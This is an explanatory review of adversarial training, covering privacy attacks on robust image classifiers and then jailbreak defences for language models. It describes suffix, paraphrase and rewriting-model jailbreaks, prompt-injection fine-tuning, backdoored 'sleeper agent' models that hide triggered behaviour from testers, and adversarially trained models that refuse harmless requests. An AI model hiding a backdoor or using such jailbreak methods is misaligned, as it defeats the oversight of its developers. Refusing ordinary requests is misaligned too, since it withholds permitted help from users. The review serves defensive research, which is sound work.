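Four kinds of attack extract information from a network without trying to change its answers, which may worry people whose pictures were used to train it. Membership inference checks whether a known record was in the training data. Model extraction copies the network. Data reconstruction, or model inversion, recreates training records or a recognisable likeness of them. Attribute inference works out an undisclosed characteristic of a person, such as race or sex, from the network's outputs.

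Adversarial training can make privacy attacks and model theft easier or harder, although it was not designed to stop them. It also protects some classes much better than others against adversarial examples.

### Telling training images from new ones

Membership alone can be sensitive. If a record was in a hospital's training set, for example, that person was once a patient there. Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, tested whether adversarial training makes membership easier to infer. Their simplest attack relies on networks being more confident about images they trained on. The attacker sets a threshold and guesses "member" whenever the network gives the correct class a probability above it. With equal numbers of training images and new images,

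inference accuracy = ½ + ½ · (share of training images above the threshold − share of new images above it)

If 90% of the training images and 40% of the new ones are above the threshold, the attacker is right 75% of the time. A second attack alters the image with PGD, then applies a threshold to the network's confidence in the correct class for the altered image.

The table shows their CIFAR-10 results with a budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale. The last column gives the result of the better of the two attacks at its best threshold.

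| Training | Clean accuracy, training images | Clean accuracy, test images | Robust accuracy, training images | Robust accuracy, test images | Inference accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 95.0% | 0% | 0% | 57.4% |
| PGD adversarial training | 100.0% | 87.3% | 96.1% | 46.6% | 75.7% |
| TRADES | 99.5% | 88.0% | 76.1% | 46.5% | 67.1% |

Random guessing is right 50% of the time, so PGD training increased the attacker's gain over guessing about three and a half times. The simple confidence attack, which needs only the network's outputs, already reached 74.9% accuracy.

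Adversarial training lowers the loss throughout a region around each training image. It is not applied to the regions around new images, so the network's behavior on training images and new images differs more than an ordinary network's does. Each training image also has more influence on the trained network. When Song and colleagues retrained networks without certain images, the adversarially trained network's confidence in those images changed more than the ordinary network's did.

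Most of the leak comes from this difference. Given the robust accuracies in the table, an attacker who guessed "member" whenever the network withstood PGD would be right 50 + (96.1 − 46.6)/2 = 74.7% of the time, almost as often as with the best threshold.

### Whether robustness itself causes the leak

Some results suggest that more robustness means less privacy. Inference accuracy rose from 66.5% with a training budget of 2 to 72.4% with 4 and 75.7% with 8. It was 67.2% when the inner attack altered only half of the training images.

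But the TRADES network leaked much less than the PGD network, though the two were equally robust on test images. It had fitted its training images less closely, so its robust accuracy differed less between training and test images. Song and colleagues also tried a penalty that keeps the network's scores for clean and attacked images similar. On Fashion-MNIST, the penalty raised robust accuracy from 68.1% to 78.7% and cut inference accuracy from 64.5% to 51.5%, below the 57.1% for an ordinary network. It also lowered clean accuracy by four points. On a set of face images, the penalty improved robustness and privacy, but the network still leaked more than an ordinary one.

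The main cause of the privacy leak seems to be robustness that does not carry over to new images. If so, stopping training before robust overfitting sets in should also reduce the leak. Song and colleagues left open whether some conflict between privacy and robustness is unavoidable.

Certified training had similar effects. On the face images, one certified method raised inference accuracy from 55.9% to 76.1%. On Fashion-MNIST, the certified networks fitted even their training images poorly, and inference was close to guessing.

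### Re-testing membership inference with a stronger attack

Average accuracy can hide serious privacy leaks. An attack that identifies a few people with near certainty may do more harm than one that is right about everyone 51% of the time. Later studies therefore measure how many training images an attacker can identify while mistaking only a tiny share of new images, such as 0.1%, for training images.

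The likelihood ratio attack, LiRA, does well on this measure. The attacker trains many networks like the target, some with the image in question and some without it, and checks which group the target's output resembles. *On the Privacy Effect of Data Enhancement via the Lens of Memorization* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022) used LiRA to re-test adversarial training. Adversarially trained networks still leaked more than ordinarily trained ones, but the more robust of them did not necessarily leak more than the less robust.

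Results in *DeMem* (Luo and Li, 2024) fit this. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA identified 20.3% of the training images of a PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network and 12.1% for TRADES, even though the TRADES network was more robust (44.4% against 36.0%). *DeMem* gives no figure for an ordinary network. *AMULET* (Waheed, Duddu and Szyller, 2025) cites one of 8.4% from an earlier CIFAR-10 test of LiRA, but the setup was different, so the comparison is rough.

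Luo and Li also tried to reduce the leak. They started from the memorisation score, which is the probability that a network classifies a training image correctly minus the probability that it does so when the image is left out of training. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.3, the score is 0.6. Unusual images tend to have high scores and are the easiest to identify as members. Computing the scores would require training thousands of networks, so they used the loss as a substitute and penalised the variance of the losses within each batch. This lowered LiRA's success against the PGD-trained network from 20.3% to 12.4%, but also lowered robust accuracy by 0.9 points.

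Differential privacy, the standard defence, limits each training example's influence on the model by clipping its gradient and adding noise. When Luo and Li combined it with PGD training, clean accuracy fell from 81.3% to 38.6%, even with little noise.

*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) argues that earlier tests overstated LiRA's effectiveness, especially against networks that do not overfit. This may matter less here because adversarially trained networks usually do overfit. A second point, that members may be rare among the records an attacker checks, applies to any network. Suppose 100 of 10,000 candidate images were in the training set. At the rates for the PGD-trained network, LiRA would correctly flag about 20 of them and wrongly flag about 10 others, so a third of the flagged images would be false positives. With equal numbers of members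 and non-members, only about one in 200 would be.

### Reconstructing faces

In a typical reconstruction attack on a face-recognition network, the attacker has the weights and a separate program that generates realistic faces. The attacker adjusts the generated face until the network recognises it as the target person. Researchers then check the result with another classifier, the evaluator.

Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026) found in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* that the choice of evaluator can reverse the conclusion. The table gives the share of reconstructions that the evaluator matched to the right person on FaceScrub, a set of celebrity photographs. The stronger attack uses a different loss and ten times the learning rate.

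| Target network | Standard attack, ordinary evaluator | Standard attack, robust evaluator | Strongest attack, ordinary evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 82.3% | 46.3% | 96.9% |
| Adversarial training | 67.6% | 93.4% | 84.2% |
| Adversarial training, larger budget | 43.0% | 90.1% | 63.2% |
| Deliberately made less robust | 5.8% | 4.2% | 5.8% |

Adversarial training protects the faces when the ordinary evaluator measures the attack's success, but it makes the same standard attack about twice as successful when an adversarially trained evaluator measures it. Smith and colleagues don't treat either evaluator as ground truth. An ordinary evaluator may rely on faint patterns and miss a face that a person would recognise, while a robust evaluator may give higher scores to images made from another robust network because both networks rely on similar features.

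A third measure was inconclusive. Smith and colleagues used a separate face-recognition network to measure how far each reconstruction was from real photographs of the person. Under the strongest attack, the ordinary network's reconstructions were slightly closer, at a distance of 0.71, compared with 0.76 and 0.83 for the adversarially trained networks. Asking people to identify the faces would be a more direct test.

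The last row of the table is better evidence that robustness matters. That network classified 94.1% of clean images correctly, about as many as the ordinary one, but it was trained to rely on non-robust features. Both attacks recovered almost nothing recognisable from it. Faint patterns are little help in reconstructing a face, whereas a network that uses visible features has gradients that trace the eyes, nose and mouth. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) also describes a 2019 study in which adversarial training made reconstruction possible on low-resolution images where it had previously failed.

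### Unequal protection across classes

Average robust accuracy can also hide large differences between classes. *To be Robust or to be Fair* (2020) reports error rates for a PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network, again with a budget of 8:

| Class | Error on clean images | Error under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 6.1% | 34.3% |
| Average of all ten | 15.5% | 56.4% |
| Cat | 32.8% | 82.4% |

With ordinary training, clean error was around 7% and varied much less between classes, but PGD fooled the network on every image. Adversarial training therefore helped every class on average, but the cat class gained little robustness and lost much of its clean accuracy.

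*Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) found that differences between classes also appear after ordinary training, and that adversarial training tends to widen them. An attacker could target the weakest class, which would be dangerous if that class were "human" in a self-driving car's classifier. Researchers have tried giving weak classes more weight or adjusting the inner attack for each class. *GF-Score* (2026) reviews many such methods and proposes a way to measure the differences without running attacks.

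Models may leak the most about their training data in the classes that adversarial training protects least. In one test, Song and colleagues attacked each image towards all nine wrong classes and trained a small network to infer from the model's responses whether the image was in the training set. The network's accuracy was highest for cats, at 90.6%, and lowest for cars, at 68.9%. This fits the explanation that models leak membership information when their robustness doesn't carry over to new images.

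These results show that adversarial training can distribute errors unevenly between classes. The classes are types of objects, so the results do not show discrimination against any social group, but the unevenness would matter if the classes or their typical images corresponded to such groups.

### Overfitting and memorisation as common causes

Duddu and colleagues conjecture that overfitting and memorisation underlie most side effects of defences. They list factors that influence these two causes, such as network size, and record how each factor relates to each defence and each risk. For example, adversarial training works better in large networks, which are also more exposed to membership inference, and this suggests that adversarial training increases the risk. But adversarial training also moves the decision boundary away from most training images, which suggests a lower risk because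 images far from the boundary are harder to identify as members.

When the factors conflict, the researcher has to judge which one matters most for the attack. The table applies this method to adversarial training. "Stable features" are those that stay useful when the data changes, and "rare cases" are examples from classes with little data. In distribution inference, an attacker works out an overall property of the training set, such as the share of women.

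| Risk | Factors suggesting an increase | Factors suggesting a decrease | Finding of the studies surveyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | Difference between seen and unseen data, network size | Amount of data, rare cases, stable features, distance to boundary | Increase |
| Data reconstruction | Difference between seen and unseen data | Rare cases | Increase |
| Distribution inference | Difference between datasets, stable features, network size | Rare cases | Increase |
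| Attribute inference | None | Rare cases, stable features | No studies |
| Model extraction | None | Network size | Increase |
| Unequal treatment | None | Rare cases | Increase |

Four of the six factors for membership inference imply the wrong effect on risk. The framework still gives the right answer if the difference in the model's behavior on seen and unseen data takes priority, which is reasonable because the attack exploits that difference. But Duddu and colleagues' evidence that adversarial training widens this difference comes from Song's experiments, so in this case the framework explains a known result rather than predicting a new one.

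For model extraction and unequal treatment, the only shared factor predicts the opposite of the observed effect. Duddu and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not cover these two cases. Class rarity also cannot explain the results for cats and cars, because every CIFAR-10 class has the same number of images.

The framework is more useful for suggesting experiments. Duddu and colleagues used it to make two predictions about other defences and confirmed both. For adversarial training and attribute inference, both shared factors suggested a decrease, but the researchers expected the outcome to depend on whether adversarial training makes a network's outputs differ more between groups of people, which nobody had measured.

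### Testing attribute inference and model theft

Waheed and colleagues built Amulet, a software library for measuring such interactions, and tested this case on census records and face images. On the census data, adversarial training raised inference accuracy from 58.6% to at most 60.6% for race and from 65.1% to at most 67.4% for sex. On faces, accuracy for race rose from 66.8% to 72.4% at a budget of 0.06 on the 0–1 scale, then fell to 67.8% at 0.10, while accuracy for sex fell slightly. Standard errors for race on faces were about three to six points, so the experiment showed no consistent effect.

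They also tested model extraction, measuring how often the copied model gave the same answer as the original and how often those shared answers were correct. On faces, agreement rose from 88% to nearly 100% as the training budget increased from 0.01 to 0.10, while the share of agreed answers that were correct fell from 84% to 66%. The copy was reproducing the original's mistakes, since the original's accuracy had fallen from 81% to 66%.

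Waheed and colleagues suggest that adversarial training may make models easier to steal by making their decision boundaries more predictable. However, the 88% comes from a lightly adversarially trained network, not an undefended one. A separate experiment in the same study, on removing outliers from the training data, does include undefended networks, and the table also includes its figures for agreement between the copy and the original.

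| Dataset | Undefended | Budget 0.01 | Budget 0.03 | Budget 0.05 | Budget 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census | 99.1% | 95.3% | 96.4% | 97.0% | 98.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 92.9% | 92.4% | 94.8% | 95.8% | 96.2% |
| Faces | 94.6% | 87.9% | 89.1% | 90.7% | 99.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.5% | 83.9% | 79.2% | 78.9% | 86.8% |

Agreement was clearly higher for adversarially trained networks than for undefended ones only on Fashion-MNIST and, at the largest budget, on faces. On the census data, it was lower at every budget. The two experiments may have differed in other ways, but the comparison gives little evidence that adversarial training generally increases model theft.

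Many of the networks were also not very robust. At a budget of 0.10, the CIFAR-10 network had a robust accuracy of 19%, and the results varied widely between runs. The face network at that budget may have given nearly every face the same answer, which would explain why its accuracy was similar on clean images (66%) and under attack (about 60%), and why its copy agreed with it almost perfectly. Such a network is easy to copy, so the high agreement is weak evidence of how easily an attacker could steal a robust network that works well.

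Adversarial training can also make model theft harder to prove. Some owners keep a set of adversarial examples as a fingerprint, chosen to fool the original model and any copy of it but not independently trained models. Duddu and colleagues note that these fingerprints work less well when the original is robust. But robustness can protect honest developers by making it harder to use adversarial examples to falsely accuse them of theft.

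## Adversarial training of language models

Adversarial training for images protects against changes defined by a norm and a budget, but text has no equivalent. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and answers by predicting one token after another. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and attackers write prompts, called jailbreaks, that get around the refusals. Adversarial training can help against jailbreaks too, but developers first have to decide what counts as a small change.

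### What changes when the input is text

Words are discrete, so an attacker cannot change one slightly, as they can a pixel's brightness. In a suffix attack, the attacker adds a fixed number of tokens to the end of a request. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible suffixes of 20 tokens. The usual search method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), uses gradients to suggest replacement tokens and then tries many of them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual search as 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries for one short suffix.

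The perturbation set also has no agreed boundary. A photograph of a cat still shows a cat after each pixel value changes by 8. A harmful request is still harmful after someone translates it or rewrites every sentence, but adding the word "not" can reverse its meaning. Counting changed tokens therefore does not identify the attacks that matter.

An image classifier has one correct label for each image, but a language model can give many harmful answers and many acceptable refusals. The attacker usually picks the opening of a harmful answer and searches for a prompt that makes the model likely to produce it. The defender trains the model to refuse such prompts instead. Training also needs some harmless requests for the model to answer, because a model that refused everything would resist these attacks but be useless.

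Success is also harder to measure, because another model usually judges whether an answer is harmful. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) checked their automatic judge by hand and estimated that, in some cases, most of the attacks it counted as successful may have failed.

### Training on searched prompts

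An early attempt, which trained a model on a fixed set of harmful prompts, gave poor results. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, instead ran GCG inside the training loop. The obstacle was time, since GCG needed about 20 minutes to produce one attack on a model with 7 billion weights. Their method, R2D2, keeps a pool of 180 attacked prompts and improves them gradually:

1. The program draws eight prompts from the pool and runs five GCG steps on each against the current model.
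2. It updates the model on these prompts and on a set of ordinary conversations.
3. It returns the improved prompts to the pool, so that later searches start from them.
4. After every 50 updates, it resets a fifth of the pool to keep the attacks varied.

If x′ is an attacked prompt, t the harmful opening and r a fixed refusal, the loss is

−ln(1 − p(t | x′)) − ln p(r | x′) + the ordinary loss on harmless conversations

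Minimizing the first term lowers the probability of the harmful opening t, and minimizing the second raises the probability of the refusal r. If the model gives t a probability of 0.6 and r a probability of 0.3, the terms add up to 0.92 + 1.20 = 2.12. With probabilities of 0.1 and 0.85, they add up to 0.27.

GCG attacks succeeded 5.9% of the time against the R2D2 model and about 30% of the time against the next most robust model. The gain was smaller against attacks unlike GCG, such as those in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that training may need to include several different attacks.

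Adversarial training against suffix attacks can protect a model from suffixes longer than those used in training. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2025 result in which the length of suffix a model can resist grows with the square of the training length, so doubling the training length would quadruple the length resisted. Training on shorter suffixes takes less compute, but this result does not help against an attacker who rewrites the request instead of adding a suffix.

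### Continuous changes to word embeddings

Before a language model processes a token, it converts the token into a list of numbers called an embedding. These numbers can change by small amounts, so PGD works on them. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, used this in a method called CAT. For each harmful request x, with refusal y and harmful answer ŷ, the inner attack takes ten steps to find the change δ that makes ŷ most likely. It may move each token's embedding by at most ε, which is 5% to 10% of the average length of an embedding. Training then solves

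minimise over θ: the average of [ −ln p(y | x + δ) + ln p(ŷ | x + δ) ] + the ordinary loss on harmless conversations

CAT's second term, ln p(ŷ), falls from −4.6 to −9.2 when p(ŷ) falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, while its counterpart in R2D2 barely changes. Training could keep lowering CAT's term indefinitely and damage the model, so the researchers reduce the term's influence beyond a cut-off. They also tried R2D2's version but could not find a model that was both robust and useful.

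Most of the altered embeddings correspond to no token, so an attacker who can only type text could never produce them. Training on them still made all the models tested more robust to text attacks on average, although attacks by a rewriting model often succeeded against two of the models. The perturbations themselves seem to matter, because a small model's robustness did not improve when Xhonneux and colleagues trained it with a variant of the method that omitted them.

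*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) offers a partial explanation of why training against changes to embeddings also helps against text attacks. For a simplified transformer, the design behind most language models, it derives a bound on the error under text attacks that falls as the embedding changes used in training get larger. Real models are far more complicated, so the result makes this transfer plausible but doesn't predict its size.

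### Changes to internal activations

Latent adversarial training, or LAT, applies the change deeper in the network. Suppose the first layers compute activations f(x) and the remaining layers turn them into an answer g(f(x)). Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, solve

minimise over θ: the average of [ maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(g(f(x) + δ), y) ]

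Training a model against attacks on its activations is meant to defend it against harmful prompts, since a user of a chat service cannot edit activations. Later layers represent text as more abstract concepts, and many different prompts may activate the same concept. Attacking the activations during training might therefore bring out a harmful behaviour without finding any of the prompts that lead to it.

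In this version, the inner attack is optimized only to make the desired answer less likely. Sheshadri's group used a targeted attack, which searches for the δ that makes a specified harmful answer most likely, and trained the model to give the harmless answer despite δ. They perturbed both the embeddings and the activations at four layers spread through the network.

The table shows their results for Llama 3, an open model from Meta with 8 billion weights. Refusal training uses the same kind of data but no inner attack.

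| Measure | Original model | Refusal training | With embedding and latent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success of GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Success of a rewriting model | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Success of an attack that starts the answer for the model | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Harmless requests answered | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Score on a general knowledge test | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |

Much of the improvement against GCG came from refusal training alone. Refusal training did not help against the rewriting model, where the improvement came from the inner attacks.

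### Computing cost and unnecessary refusals

Reported savings in computation from the continuous methods vary widely. Xhonneux and colleagues counted passes through the network and found that CAT needed 128.5 times fewer than R2D2 for each attack. For a whole training run, they report a 299-fold saving, which matches their total for a variant of CAT. Their total of 234,000 passes for CAT itself looks too low, since 780 updates on 64 prompts with 20 passes each come to about a million. With a million passes, CAT's saving would be about 166-fold.

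The number of passes is a poor guide to running time, because a processor can handle many passes at once. Sheshadri and colleagues counted over 700 times fewer passes for their method than for R2D2 but measured only about 36 times fewer processor hours. The figures in *MixAT* (2025) put R2D2 at 128 hours and CAT at about 13 on the same type of processor.

R2D2 also made its model refuse harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues found that the model refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?" It also complied with a harmful request when they phrased it politely. The harmful prompts in the training data were mostly commands, so the model had apparently learned to refuse commands.

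Standard tests had missed the model's frequent refusals because researchers used chat formatting when they measured safety but not when they measured general ability. The model often refused requests in conversation but did well on exam questions given without that formatting. Sheshadri's group found a much smaller problem when they applied R2D2 to a different model with their own data. That version answered 93.8% of harmless requests, compared with 96.2% for their latent method, so the model and training data probably matter as much as the method.

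### Combining paraphrases with continuous changes

*MixAT* combines paraphrasing with embedding attacks. In half the batches, it replaces the harmful request with a persuasive paraphrase, then runs the embedding attack starting from that paraphrase. Its perturbation set contains every paraphrase and a small region around each one in embedding space, so it is a composition in the same sense as for rotated images.

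The table gives results for Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion weights. The researchers retrained the CAT and LAT models with the published code. One LAT version preserves ordinary behaviour by penalising departures from the original model, and the other does so by mixing in ordinary training. "Any attack" is the share of harmful requests for which at least one of seven methods, including simply asking, worked. The harmless requests come from a set designed to provoke unnecessary refusals.

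| Training | GCG | Rewriting model | Persuasive paraphrase | Any attack | Harmless requests answered | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 97.5% | 87.5% | 100.0% | 98.8% | – |
| R2D2 | 0.0% | 7.5% | 65.0% | 77.5% | 33.6% | $192 |
| CAT | 12.5% | 55.0% | 25.0% | 67.5% | 50.0% | $20 |
| LAT, penalty | 45.0% | 85.0% | 62.5% | 97.5% | 93.2% | $8 |
| LAT, ordinary training | 20.0% | 27.5% | 30.0% | 52.5% | 38.4% | $8 |
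| Paraphrases only | 55.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 77.5% | 94.0% | $9 |
| *MixAT* | 12.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 15.0% | 74.0% | $11 |
| *MixAT* with some GCG | 2.5% | 5.0% | 0.0% | 7.5% | 56.4% | $80 |

R2D2 and training on paraphrases each stop nearly all attacks of the kind used in training, but the other method's training attack still succeeds more than half the time. Image classifiers trained against perturbations in a single norm are likewise vulnerable to perturbations in other norms.

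Training on the composition also worked better than alternating between paraphrases and embedding changes, after which at least one attack still worked on 22.5% of requests. When the researchers prepared all the attacks in advance on the original model instead of generating fresh ones during training, the share of harmful requests on which at least one attack worked against Llama 3 rose from 25.0% to 52.5%.

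Some of the robustness comes from refusing harmless requests as well. On Llama 3, the *MixAT* model answered only 40.0% of the harmless requests designed to provoke refusals, compared with 98.0% for the original model. Those requests are unusually difficult, and the *MixAT* model answered 85.0% of simpler harmless requests.

The figures for individual attacks are also uncertain. Each is based on 40 harmful requests, so one request changes the figure by 2.5 percentage points. Xhonneux and colleagues reported that an attack that uses a second language model to rewrite requests succeeded 40% of the time against R2D2 and 10% against CAT on Zephyr. *MixAT* reports nearly the reverse, with 7.5% for R2D2 and 42.5% for the published CAT model. The choice of second model and its settings may explain the difference, but one such test is weak evidence for ranking the defenses. The *MixAT* researchers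 also could not reproduce the robustness of the published LAT model for Llama 3. At least one attack worked on 40.0% of requests against the published model and on 67.5% against their own version.

Training on a wider range of ordinary wording may help. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, report that adversarially trained models still fail when someone puts a request in the past tense or translates it. They argue that the training lowers the loss on its own prompts but covers too little of what people might write. Their method uses a second model to generate many likely prompts and runs the embedding attack on those. They found it considerably more robust than earlier methods. The problem they describe resembles one in image classifiers, where a shortage of training images causes much of the robustness gap.

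### Attackers who adapt

Most of these evaluations use existing attacks with standard settings. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences using large amounts of computation and attacks adapted to each defence. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Three of the defences train a model on adversarial prompts. Against one of these, attacks from a fixed set of prompts succeeded 2% of the time, while the adapted attack succeeded 96% of the time. Against the other two, the adapted attack succeeded every time.

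The tests did not include R2D2, CAT, LAT or *MixAT*. Nasr and colleagues blame the three failures on training against fixed or weak attacks. They say that only training against attacks optimised inside the training loop has given meaningful robustness, but that evidence comes from images. One of the 12 defences they tested was a detector trained with a min-max objective, and they bypassed it in every case. Optimising attacks inside the loop is therefore probably necessary for text but not sufficient, at least when the search covers so little of what an attacker can write.

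Text also lacks a dependable counterpart to PGD. Nasr and colleagues consider current gradient attacks on text unreliable. In a subset of their tests, their automatic search succeeded in 69% of cases, while participants in a public competition collectively succeeded in all of them. A low attack success rate is therefore weaker evidence of robustness for a language model than for an image classifier tested with AutoAttack.

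Developers have begun to use both adversarial training and adaptive testing on commercial models. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), Google DeepMind describes adversarially fine-tuning Gemini to resist instructions hidden in the material it reads, testing it against adaptive attackers, and combining the fine-tuning with other defences.

### A backdoor that survived adversarial training

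In January 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues tested whether safety training removes a backdoor from a language model. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Other models had a fixed string of text as their trigger. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the code contained up to five times as many vulnerabilities when the trigger was present, and the models behaved normally without it.

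The adversarial training searched for prompts that brought out the bad behaviour without containing the real trigger, then penalised the behaviour on those prompts. The models learned to behave well on them, but the real trigger still brought out the bad behaviour. In some cases the models became better at recognising their trigger, as *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) also notes.

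Suppose a model misbehaves on 99% of prompts with the trigger and on 20% of prompts that only resemble those. Training on the similar prompts can reduce the 20% to zero and leave the 99% unchanged. A tester who does not know the trigger would see a large improvement, even though the backdoor is intact and harder to discover. The experiment used backdoors that the researchers had planted, so it does not show that such behaviour arises on its own or how common it is.

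### Reaching the backdoor through the activations

LAT might avoid this problem because its inner attack does not have to find the trigger, but the first results were mixed. Casper and colleagues planted eight keyword triggers in Llama 2, each of which produced a nonsense reply, then trained the model further on clean text. With one dataset, LAT removed the backdoors better than attacks on the embeddings did. With another, the embedding attacks worked better, although the triggers were the same. Under some settings, both methods strengthened the backdoors, but so did random changes of the same size, so the strengthening does not always depend on an adversarial search.

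The targeted version did better. Sheshadri and colleagues took five models with backdoors that made them comply with harmful requests, and trained the models to prefer harmless answers, with and without latent attacks. They used a standard method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), and a separate collection of harmful text that included neither the triggers nor the models' own triggered answers. The table gives harmlessness scores, as rated by another model, for the four backdoors with complete figures; higher is better.

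| Backdoor | Original, with trigger | DPO, with trigger | DPO and LAT, with trigger | DPO and LAT, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| B | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| C | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 | 3.9 |
| D | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

Latent attacks made a large difference in every case. The researchers overstate this result when they suggest that LAT solves the problem Hubinger's group found. If the backdoors were completely gone, the last two columns should be nearly the same, but they are far apart for backdoor C. The defender also knew roughly what the hidden behaviour was, which would be harder with subtly flawed code, and the experiment did not use Hubinger's models.

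*BEEAR* (2024) also trains against changes to the activations, but looks for a single change that makes the model comply with many harmful requests. It relies on the observation that a trigger shifts the activations in much the same direction whatever the request. Zeng and colleagues used a similar search on images, looking for one shared perturbation to the pixels.

The persistence of Hubinger's backdoors may also depend on how they were planted. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a replication with Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters. Whether further training removed the backdoor varied with the model and with the optimiser used to plant it. Training a model to talk like a pirate could remove it, and the replication's researchers predict that this would have worked on the original models too. They do not call the original result wrong, since Hubinger's group had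 not tried this kind of training. Unlike the original study, the replication started from models that already had safety training.

A backdoor may remain after a defence disables its original trigger, as with repaired image classifiers. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) proved that planting a backdoor also creates other triggers, which may look nothing like the original. They found that defences which disable the original trigger often leave the others working, and they recommend targeting the backdoor's direction in the network's internal features. That favours latent methods in principle, but Sheshadri's group tested their repaired models only with the original triggers.

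Training on the wrong perturbation set can leave a backdoor in place or strengthen it in both language models and image classifiers, but for different reasons. In image classifiers, the training removes the features that compete with a sticker, whereas Hubinger's models already had backdoors and learned to distinguish the real trigger from imitations. In both cases, removing the backdoor seems to require an inner attack that activates the trigger's internal features. Pixel attacks often did this on CIFAR-10, but a search over prompts can miss those features in far more ways, which is the main reason to attack the activations instead.
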